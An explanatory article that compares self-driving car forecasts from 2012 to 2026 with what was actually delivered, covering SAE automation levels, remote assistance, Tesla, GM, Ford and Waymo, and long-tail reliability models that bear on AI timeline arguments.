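# Failed forecasts of self-driving cars and what they say about AI timelines

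## What does "self-driving" mean, and what counts as a forecast of it?

A self-driving car is a car that software can drive without a person watching the road. Engineers have shown versions of one since the 1980s, and between about 2012 and 2019 carmakers, technology companies and commentators predicted that such cars would be common by dates between 2018 and 2021. Those dates passed without self-driving cars becoming common. Robotaxis, which passengers hail with a phone and which have no driver on board, reached the public later, city by city. Waymo, which began as a Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominates the robotaxi business in the United States.

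People now cite this history in arguments about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many of these forecasts concern AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human direction. Others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the full range of human mental work, though forecasters define it differently. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI research for Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that many of his intuitions come from those years. The blogger strangecosmos quotes the exchange at length in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. Whether the driving forecasts can support arguments about AI timelines depends on what forecasters predicted, which depends largely on what they meant by terms like "self-driving".

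Karpathy traces self-driving demonstrations back to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. In the 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged races for robotic vehicles, and Carnegie Mellon's entry, an SUV named Boss, won the $2 million Urban Challenge in 2007. Google hired people from this field, including Chris Urmson, who had played a key role on the Carnegie Mellon teams and went on leave to join Google's car project. The project began road tests in 2009. By the time Google made it public in October 2010, its Toyota Priuses had driven more than 140,000 miles in California with trained operators aboard, Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that the cars had driven just over 1,000 miles without any human intervention.

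### Who acts when the lane is blocked

The usual scale for driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels, which differ in who does each part of the driving: steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the road, and coping when something fails. Suppose a car is on a city street at eleven at night, and a road crew has closed its lane with cones, leaving no obvious way past.

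| Level | SAE's name | Who deals with the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver does everything. Automatic emergency braking may cut in for a moment, but SAE does not count that as automation. |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Software handles either steering or speed. The driver does the rest, including spotting the cones. |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Software handles steering and speed together. The driver still watches the road and must step in if the software misses the cones. |
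| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software does all the driving and the person may look away. If it cannot cope, it sounds an alert, and the person has at least several seconds to take over. |
| 4 | High driving automation | Software does all the driving. If it cannot get past, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. Anyone on board is a passenger. |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As at Level 4, but on any road and in any conditions that a typical driver could manage. |

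In ordinary use, "driver assistance" covers Levels 1 and 2, since in both a person must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is driver assistance in this sense. The legal scholars Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that its driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road at all times.

Google went straight for Level 4 instead of moving up the table one level at a time. It had first tried a car that drove itself most of the time and relied on a person for the rest. Employees who used the cars relaxed so much that they might not have been ready to take over in an emergency, according to the Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014). *The Handoff Problem* (2026), a blog post, reproduces an account in which in-car cameras caught some of them climbing into the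 back seat. Google responded by abandoning that approach and designing a car with no human backup.

Unlike a Level 5 car, a Level 4 car drives itself only within operating limits, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours its makers designed it for (engineers call these limits the "operational design domain"). A Level 4 car limited to daytime would never encounter traffic cones at eleven at night, because it would be in the depot. One of SAE's own examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is the airport shuttle on its enclosed track, which has been running at Level 4 for decades. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2021" therefore tells readers very little unless it specifies operating limits, because airport shuttles had reached Level 4 long before anyone made the forecast.

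The scale is also loose because SAE has no test for a level. The manufacturer assigns it, based on what the designers intend the finished system to do. During the 2010s, companies kept a safety driver in their test cars, an employee behind the wheel who watched the software and took over when it erred. Under SAE's rules, a test car designed to become Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had Level 4 cars on public roads years before it was willing to send one out with nobody inside.

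### Help from a distance

Suppose the car at the cones is a robotaxi, and its software cannot determine which lane the cones close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes almost exactly this case. The car sends a request to an operations centre, where an employee looks through its cameras and at a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, then tells the car which lane is closed and which to use. In harder cases the employee draws a suggested path. In Waymo's example, the path runs over a private driveway to let a truck out of a narrow street. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice.

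This is remote assistance, which SAE distinguishes from remote driving, where a distant person steers and brakes in real time. In practice the distinction can blur. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, wrote to seven American companies about their remote staff. All seven use them, and Tesla replied that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help. Smith and Wansley cite a figure of once every four to five miles for one robotaxi company in late 2023. For Waymo there is only indirect evidence. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is too few people to be steering most of the cars, but they could still be giving a good deal of advice.

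Advice is not always enough. In early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get into the car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, thinks a car that needs such help falls short of self-driving, and that remote help "is not what level 4 promises". SAE's text counts against this view, since both of its worked examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 vehicles, one of them stuck at roadworks. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, draws a finer distinction based on what the car does while it waits for an answer. The car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or gets itself to a safe stop, but Level 3 is arguably the better label if it pauses in a live traffic lane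 where no human driver would.

The question became practical on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but some asked for confirmation first, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked junctions. Some of those cars were not behaving as Level 4 vehicles by Smith's test, but they may have been under SAE's current wording, because a stop in the car's own path of travel can qualify as safe. Smith has been pushing for four years to tighten that definition.

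### A phrase that changed its meaning

In May 2014, Google presented the self-driving car as a car for everyone. In *Just press go*, it asked readers to imagine a lunchtime trip downtown with no time set aside for parking, and older people keeping their freedom after giving up their car keys. Brooks recalls the same picture of a privately owned family car that would drive itself wherever its owner told it to go. Today, he writes, people who speak of self-driving cars mean a taxi service that feels like Uber without the driver. Smith and Wansley agree that "automated vehicle" has become nearly a synonym for "robotaxi", because Waymo, the American market leader, runs its cars only in fleets. Most American systems work only inside a mapped boundary, in a small number of warm-weather cities. In an interview that strangecosmos quotes, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, places the company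 at Level 4 and avoids predicting when Level 5 might come.

Meanwhile, "self-driving" also came to be used for driver-assistance systems. SAE advises against using the term at all. Waymo dropped it in January 2021, explaining in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) that some carmakers were applying it to systems that a licensed driver had to oversee. Even so, Smith's *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that the term fits only a system whose user need not pay attention. Tesla has continued to use the name for a product that does not meet that definition.

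Whether a forecast like "self-driving cars by 2020" was right depends on which meaning is used. If it means a product with "self-driving" in its name, the forecast was right, since Tesla was already selling one. If it means a taxi without a driver in a mapped area, it was just about right, because Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020. If it means a family car that can drive itself anywhere, it was wrong in 2020 and would still be wrong today. If Brooks remembers the period correctly, most people who heard such forecasts had the family car in mind, and that is the fairest reading unless the forecaster specified something narrower.

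Sceptics have the same trouble. On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". But the service has people in the loop, and its cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. So instead of simply marking himself wrong, he created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but may not be. A scorer who accepts SAE's view of remote assistance would judge his prediction more harshly.

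### Four kinds of statement

Lists of failed predictions tend to mix statements that commit their makers to different things. A production target, for example, is the number of vehicles a company plans to build or buy. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars. Seven years later, by strangecosmos's count, it had about 2,000 vehicles in commercial service. The contract said "up to" from the start, though, and a company that wants to be sure of its supply may order far more than it expects to need.

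A product announcement commits a company to making something, but not to a date when the public will have it. In 2014, for example, Google announced a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. It planned to let selected members of the public use 100 of these cars, but only once it judged them safe enough, and it named no date.

A forecast can also give a probability with a date, such as a 60% chance by 2025. Only this form lets a reader check, over many forecasts, whether someone's confidence was justified. Brooks's "no earlier than 2032" comes close, since it amounts to a probability near zero for every year before 2032, but it gives no probability for 2032 onwards.

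Headlines should be considered separately from forecasts, because the person who writes a headline is often not the person making the forecast. In October 2010, Robohub's headline, *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), suggested that driverless cars had arrived. But a backup driver was always behind the wheel, as the project's leader, Sebastian Thrun, had written and the Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported. Robohub's text also included Thrun's forecast that deployment was more than eight years away. That forecast held up, but anyone who remembers only the headline will think of the episode as hype.

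### Three dates

Even a careful forecast can be wrong if it doesn't distinguish between the first demonstration, the first service without a driver, and wide use. The first demonstration was in 1986, if Carnegie Mellon's truck counts, and had certainly happened by about 2014, when a friend at what is now Waymo took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto. Karpathy remembers the drive as perfect, and he thought at the time that the technology was very close.

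The first public service without a driver took about six more years. Waymo began testing without safety drivers in Arizona in 2017 and opened its ride service, Waymo One, to the public in 2020.

Wide use is harder to date because nobody has agreed on a threshold. By April 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to figures in *The Handoff Problem*. Smith and Wansley report that it already had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco in late 2025, so self-driving cars are arguably in wide use there. Karpathy's threshold is the point where people no longer bother to get a driving licence, which no American city has reached.

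## What was promised, and what had arrived by the promised date?

The table below compares twelve statements by companies or their leaders with what existed on the promised date and what exists in early December 2026. It follows the wording used at the time, because retellings tend to drop conditions and move dates. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said a million robotaxis would take a year or perhaps fifteen months, "but next year for sure", so his deadline was the end of 2020. The Gazette's *Musk* (2019), a Bloomberg story published that week, put it at the middle of 2020.

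| Who and when | Claim | Due | What existed then | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | Invited Phoenix residents rode in Waymo minivans with a safety driver | Public driverless rides in about 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Hands-off driver assistance for Japanese motorways | Driver assistance |
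| Volvo, December 2013 | 100 self-driving cars in customers' hands in Gothenburg | 2017 | A few families had cars with ordinary driver assistance | No self-driving Volvo on sale |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car, without steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers carried Lyft passengers in Miami | No robotaxi programme |
| John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder, September 2016 | Fully autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft cars, and Lyft had just sold its self-driving unit | People still drive most Lyft cars |
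| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | An owner's coast-to-coast trip under supervision |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | GM has left the business |
| Waymo, May 2018 | An order for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | No end date | Fewer than 1,000 vehicles of all makes two years later | About 4,000 vehicles of other makes |
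| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | Roughly 2,000 registered in Texas, plus a Florida fleet |
| Musk, January 2025 | A paid service in Austin with nobody supervising | June 2025 | A service with a Tesla employee in each car | A service without them |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population, if regulators agree | End of 2025 | Services in two areas, with staff on board | Eight cities in two states |
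| Musk, January 2026 | Dozens of major cities, if regulators agree | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Eight cities in two states |

Ten of the twelve have passed their deadlines. The minivan order had no deadline, and the last forecast has four weeks left. On a plain reading, none of the ten came true on time. Brin's arguably came closest. Waymo began giving rides to invited families around Phoenix in April 2017, before his five years were up. Ordinary people could then ride in a car that drove itself, but with a Waymo employee behind the wheel.

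Modest targets did no better than ambitious ones. Volvo promised only 100 cars, on selected roads in its home city, and missed its target as clearly as Nissan, which had promised several models for the general market.

### Tesla

Musk told the Financial Times in September 2013 that Tesla's cars should be able to handle 90% of miles driven within three years. According to the timeline in *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin, 2019), he said in June 2015 that full self-driving was three years away, and in December 2015 that it was about two years away.

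Musk made the best-remembered forecast on a conference call on 19 October 2016. He said that every Tesla leaving the factory now had the hardware for Level 5. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars could not yet drive completely on their own, and that Musk expected it to take some time to validate the software and win regulators' approval. On the call, Musk also set a goal that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch, including the charger" (quoted in Brown, 2021, *Tesla Full Self-Driving reveal, 5 years on*).

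This promise was much smaller than a product, because it required only one car to make one trip, on a route that engineers could choose and rehearse. Musk repeated it in April 2017, and in February 2018 said the drive was probably three months away, "six months at the outside". The drive had slipped because the code was not ready to go out to all Tesla vehicles, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car*. In October 2021 Brown noted that the trip still had not happened. The nearest equivalent came at the turn of 2026, when a Tesla owner named David Moss reported driving from Los Angeles to the coast of South Carolina without having to correct the software. Moss supervised throughout, as Tesla requires, and had to plug the car in.

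At an investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla's software would be "feature-complete" by the end of that year, meaning roughly that it could attempt every part of a journey. He said that by the second quarter of 2020 Tesla would be confident that the person in the car did not need to touch the wheel or look out of the window, and that some regulators would start to agree by the end of 2020. He also said, "We will have over a million robo taxis on the road."

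Tesla planned to reach that figure of a million with a software update that would turn cars its customers already owned into robotaxis, which they could then put on a shared network. The plan therefore depended almost entirely on the update, which Tesla did not deliver on time. At the end of 2020, a small group of customers had a trial version of the software, released that October, which they had to supervise. In December Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its systems were closer to Level 2, Brown reports. A month later Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive more reliably than a human within the year. This was a forecast, so it did not contradict what Tesla had told the department about its current systems, but 2021 also ended without such a car.

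Musk made similar forecasts in each of the next three years. In January 2025, he announced that Tesla would launch its unsupervised software in Austin by June and expand to other American cities soon afterwards, Fortune (2025) reported. The service opened on schedule on 22 June, but only to invited passengers, and it was still supervised by a Tesla employee who sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car.

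The service expanded more slowly than Musk had said it would. Brooks puts the first Austin fleet at 30 cars. In October 2025 Musk said it would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double, which would have made 60. The list of cities for 2025 also included Phoenix, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston, but none had the service when the year ended.

Progress in 2026 has been much faster. Tesla took its employees out of some Austin cars in January, and by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla therefore met the June 2025 promise about seven months late for some cars and about fourteen months late for the fleet, a far shorter delay than any before. It opened in Dallas and Houston in April, in three Florida cities in July, and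 in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Brooks's claim in his January scorecard that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" now looks wrong.

Musk's forecasts for 2026 were still far too high. In April 2025 he predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026. On 4 December the Texas vehicle register listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, which includes all cars permitted to operate, whether or not they are carrying passengers. The dates for Tesla's driver assistance are slipping too. In January Musk expected Europe and China to approve it in February, and at the shareholder meeting on 3 December he hoped for both approvals that month, as 刘 (2026) reports in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. Tesla's Chinese branch has renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving".

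### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors, which had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise in 2016, told investors in November 2017 that it expected to launch robotaxis at scale in dense urban areas in 2019. Two months later it unveiled a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked the federal safety regulator for permission to put the car on the road.

GM withdrew its forecast before the promised date. In July 2019 Dan Ammann, who had moved from GM's presidency to run Cruise, wrote that the company needed to do much more testing and would not open its service that year. GM's mistaken public forecast had stood for about twenty months, and Ammann did not replace it with a new date. This was better than announcing the same product every year, and GM should get some credit for it when people score forecasts from the period.

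Cruise eventually built what GM had described. It gave its first driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, a little over two years after the end of 2019, and began charging for them that summer. At first, the rides were available only late at night, in part of the city, and at no more than 30 miles per hour. Brooks recalls that the cars stopped working at "a hint of fog", a serious restriction in San Francisco. By mid-2023 Cruise had several hundred cars and was opening in other cities, and Brooks ranks it as the American leader at that time, ahead of Waymo.

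Cruise lost that position within weeks. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about twenty feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, accusing the company of withholding information about the crash, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide.

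GM stopped funding its robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to scale up and an increasingly competitive market. It moved Cruise's engineers to its work on driver assistance, and now aims for a Level 3 system for motorways in 2028. Brooks still sees the old Cruise cars around San Francisco, without their orange paint and driven by people, and supposes that GM is using them to collect data.

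GM's 2019 forecast was off by two years on when its cars could carry the public without a driver. But GM had also forecast a business, and the service lasted about twenty months and was followed by a write-off.

### Ford and Argo AI

On 16 August 2016, Ford said it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial operation in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. This was more careful than most retellings suggest, since Ford did not promise a family car that could drive itself anywhere. The forecast was specific enough that its failure does not depend on how strictly "self-driving" is defined.

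In February 2017 Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a new Pittsburgh company that would write the driving software. Volkswagen later invested too. Ford first retreated publicly in April 2019, when Jim Hackett, then its chief executive, told an audience in Detroit that the industry had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. He kept the 2021 date but warned that the first vehicles would have narrow uses, inside mapped boundaries. A year later Ford postponed the commercial launch to 2022, citing the pandemic's effect on customers' behaviour.

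In December 2021, the last month before the original deadline passed, people in Miami could use the Lyft app to hail a Ford running Argo's software. The car had a safety driver and a steering wheel. In May 2022, Argo began running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, though only its employees could ride in them.

Five months later Ford closed the company. On 26 October 2022 it reported a $2.7 billion write-down and said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Jim Farley, who had replaced Hackett, thought profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. He told analysts that the industry had put about $100 billion into Level 4 and that no one had found a profitable business model at scale. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance and Level 3.

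Ford gave up after its partner's cars had started driving with nobody at the wheel, so the closure is poor evidence that the driving could not be done. It much more strongly suggests that Ford's managers had lost confidence in when the technology would become profitable.

### Eighteen out of eighteen

Ford, GM and Tesla may not be representative, so it helps to look at a wider sample. Brooks has one in a 2017 chart of twenty predictions by major executives, which he has updated for years as the dates pass. By January 2026, eighteen had come due, some of them seven years earlier. He counts none of the eighteen as fulfilled, and some of the executives had since retracted theirs.

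Brooks claims that no prediction came true by its date and that none has come true since. The second claim depends heavily on his view that a car which calls on remote staff is not driverless. If a Waymo ride with remote assistance counts as driverless, then at least the simplest kind of prediction, that the public would be able to ride in driverless cars, has now come true.

By Brooks's standard, none of the ten forecasts in the table above that have fallen due came true on time, and none has come true since. If remote assistance is acceptable, still none came true on time, because no company was carrying the public without a driver in 2017 or 2019, and the later forecasts were about particular companies or very large numbers of cars. But three did come true late. Brin's came true in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in part of the Phoenix area. GM's did in 2022,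 if a few hundred cars count as "at scale", and Musk's promise for Austin did in 2026. The other seven fail under either standard, including the forecasts about Ford, Nissan and Volvo, which Waymo's success does not fulfil.

California requires robotaxi companies to report their operations, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops there in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly one every 200 miles, whereas Brooks had written that the companies' cars were believed to need help "every few miles". The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a count of stops could leave out advice given to a moving car. There were about 4 stops for every 100 rides, so at most about 4% of the quarter's California rides included one. Excluding all of those rides would still leave close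 to four million driverless rides in three months.

All eighteen forecasts in the chart failed, but that is also only weak evidence of how often technology forecasts fail in general. The executives were looking at the same demonstrations in the same few years, and many were competing for the same engineers and investors. If one shared mistake explains most of the failures, then most of them amount to a single large error.

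### Service in late 2026

Waymo's service has grown so quickly that counts go out of date within weeks. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) then put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. By 20 October the second count had risen to 15, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). In January, Brooks had thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten by the end of the year.

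The service in a city on these lists may not be open to everyone. The September openings were gradual and limited to people who had signed up in advance. Waymo did not let everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa download the app and call a car until 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Service areas are also growing. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five regions within a week in late October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

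Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October, roughly double the estimate of a little over 1,800 that Brooks quotes for August 2025, fourteen months earlier. Most of the cars are still in the places where Waymo started. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for September, which include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Those three areas account for about 70% of the cars on Bloomberg's list, while San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each.

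Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. It was Waymo's busiest month there, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, and Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California were without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Part of this may be preparation for new areas. It may also mean that Waymo has been adding cars faster than customers, which would be a real problem for a business whose case rests on saving the driver's wages.

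Meanwhile, new forecasts keep appearing. Waymo's are production targets, like the Chrysler order. It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and has raised $5 billion of debt that will pay for some of them. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of this year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks when the last doubling took more than a year.

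Tesla's service runs without staff on board in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, though in several of these places it covers only a small part of the city. In the San Francisco Bay Area every Tesla on the service still has a safety driver, so it is not yet a robotaxi service there. Tesla says its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles without a driver by December, about the distance Waymo covers in California in a month. The Tesla figure is from the company's safety report, as cited in 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

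Tesla has also started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas. It plans to sell "a few" to private buyers in December, which would be the first real test in years of the self-driving family car. When a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff move it remotely, and Tesla has not finished the software that would let an owner do so, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Amazon's Zoox, the other American operator, began charging for rides in Las Vegas only in August.

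China has services on a similar scale. Baidu, the search company, reported that its Apollo Go robotaxis gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and that weekly rides passed 250,000 that October, close to Waymo's level at the time. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, had nearly 1,000 vehicles in November 2025 and was aiming for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. These services show that the technology depends less on one company than the American record alone suggests. They do little to improve the record of the forecasts, because they also reached this size several years after 2020.

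### How late

The delay was different for the first demonstration, the first driverless service and wide use.

Cars had driven themselves in front of audiences before any of these forecasts were made, so there was no general delay in reaching a first demonstration. The only demonstration in the table is Tesla's coast-to-coast drive, which was due at the end of 2017. An owner completed a similar drive eight years later, with a person watching the road the whole way. No one has yet completed the drive on the original terms.

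The companies that launched a public driverless service did so two to five years late. Brin's five-year deadline passed in September 2017, and Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, three years late. Cruise was a little over two years late. Tesla had promised robotaxis for 2020 and first carried the public with no employee in the car in January 2026, about five years late. Ford never launched such a service, so averaging only the companies that did would understate how far off the forecasts were.

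Self-driving cars are still not in wide use, so the full delay cannot be measured yet. Lyft's deadline for providing most of its rides in self-driving cars passed five years ago. Tesla's deadline for a million robotaxis passed six years ago, and it has registered about 0.2% of that number in Texas.

Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. When it announced its Jaguar order in March 2018, it said that the cars, up to 20,000 of them by about 2022, could serve a million trips a day. This was more a statement of capacity than a forecast of demand, but it puts a number on "wide use". In October 2026 Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, so it would need to grow fourteenfold to reach a million a day. Weekly rides rose tenfold from May 2024 to April 2026, and at that pace Waymo would get there around the start of 2029. At California's growth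 rate of 50% a year to September, it would take until 2033. The four-year plan would then be between seven and eleven years late.

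## Why did rare situations take so long to master?

Self-driving cars could give a flawless ride years before any company was willing to take the driver out. Karpathy had a perfect ride in 2014, about six years before Waymo's public launch. He uses the term demo-to-product gap for the difference between a system that works in a demonstration and one that works whenever people use it. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained the gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "march of nines".

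Each added nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%. Karpathy thinks every nine takes about the same amount of work, and a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He says his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years at Tesla. He thinks the gap between a demonstration and a reliable product is widest where failures have serious consequences, and for the same reason he expects AI agents to need similar work to become reliable.

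Karpathy doesn't say what the nines measure, so this example uses ten-mile rides. A car that completes 90% of them without a failure fails about once every 100 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, according to federal statistics cited in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. People therefore complete about 99.998% of ten-mile rides without a reported crash, so the car in the demonstration, at 90%, is between three and four nines short. Closing that gap at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla would take six to nine years. Counting from 2014, that would be between 2020 and 2023, when Waymo and Cruise opened their services. The match is partly luck, because the calculation applies one company's pace to others and treats every failure as a crash.

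The same example shows why Karpathy's ride was misleading. Even if the car failed every 100 miles, nine in ten passengers would have come away with the same impression he did.

### A model of the long tail

The usual explanation for the pace described by Karpathy's rule is the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a car is safe. A simple model illustrates how a long tail could slow progress, though its numbers do not come from any company's data.

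Suppose that situations of kind *i* turn up at random, at a rate of rᵢ per mile. The car fails the first time it meets each kind, and engineers then fix that kind for good. After m miles, the chance that kind *i* has not yet turned up is exp(−rᵢ·m). Adding up the kinds that the car has still to meet gives the expected number of failures per mile:

D(m) = Σ rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ·m)

How fast the failure rate falls depends on how many kinds of situation there are and how their rates vary. Suppose there are ten kinds, and each turns up once per 1,000 miles. The car at first fails every 100 miles, and every further 2,300 miles of driving cuts the failure rate tenfold. With a small test fleet, the car could master all ten in weeks.

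If the list of situations is endless, the most common kind might turn up once every 100 miles, the second a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. Replacing the sum with an integral gives D(m) ≈ ½·√(π·r₁/m), where r₁ is the rate of the most common kind. The failure rate now falls only as 1/√m, so adding another nine of reliability takes a hundred times as many miles.

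| Miles driven so far | Miles per failure, ten kinds | Miles per failure, endless list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 million | 1,100 |
| 1 million | No failures left in practice | 11,000 |
| 100 million | No failures left in practice | 113,000 |
| 10 billion | No failures left in practice | 1.1 million |

The factor of a hundred comes from assuming that the rates drop off as 1/k². If they dropped off as 1/k³, each nine would take about 32 times as many miles as the one before, and with a slower drop-off of 1/k^1.5, it would take a thousand times as many. Under any power law of this kind, each nine takes far more miles than the last.

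Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work can still be true if the fleet keeps growing. If total miles double every year, multiplying them by a hundred takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 years, and so does the next hundredfold increase. A team of steady size would then work the same number of years on each nine, even though each one took a hundred times as many miles as the last.

Yearly doubling roughly matches how mileage grew when most of the forecasts were made. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles by October 2010. Kalra and Paddock put the total at about 1.3 million by the end of 2015, and Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* announced 10 million in October 2018. That is a 71-fold increase in eight years, or a doubling about every 16 months. In the model, eight years of growth at that rate adds slightly less than one nine.

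Driverless miles have grown faster. Waymo (2023) reported completing its first million by February 2023. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million by September 2025. The total more than doubled in the next nine months. At that pace, a nine would take about four and a half years.

Even this is slower than the two or three nines in five years that Karpathy remembers. For the model to match that pace, Tesla's miles would have had to grow six- to sixteenfold every year. It is more likely that the model is too pessimistic in assuming that engineers learn to handle a situation only after a car meets it on the road.

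### How many miles it takes to be sure

A company that has made failures rare must also find out how rare they are, and this takes a great many miles too. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true death rate is λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is exp(−λ·n). To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a deathless run so long that a car with the human rate would manage it only one time in twenty. Setting exp(−λ·n) equal to 1/20 gives

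n = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Estimating the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. If a tester counts x deaths, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96/√x from chance alone. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. At a time when Google had 55 cars, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

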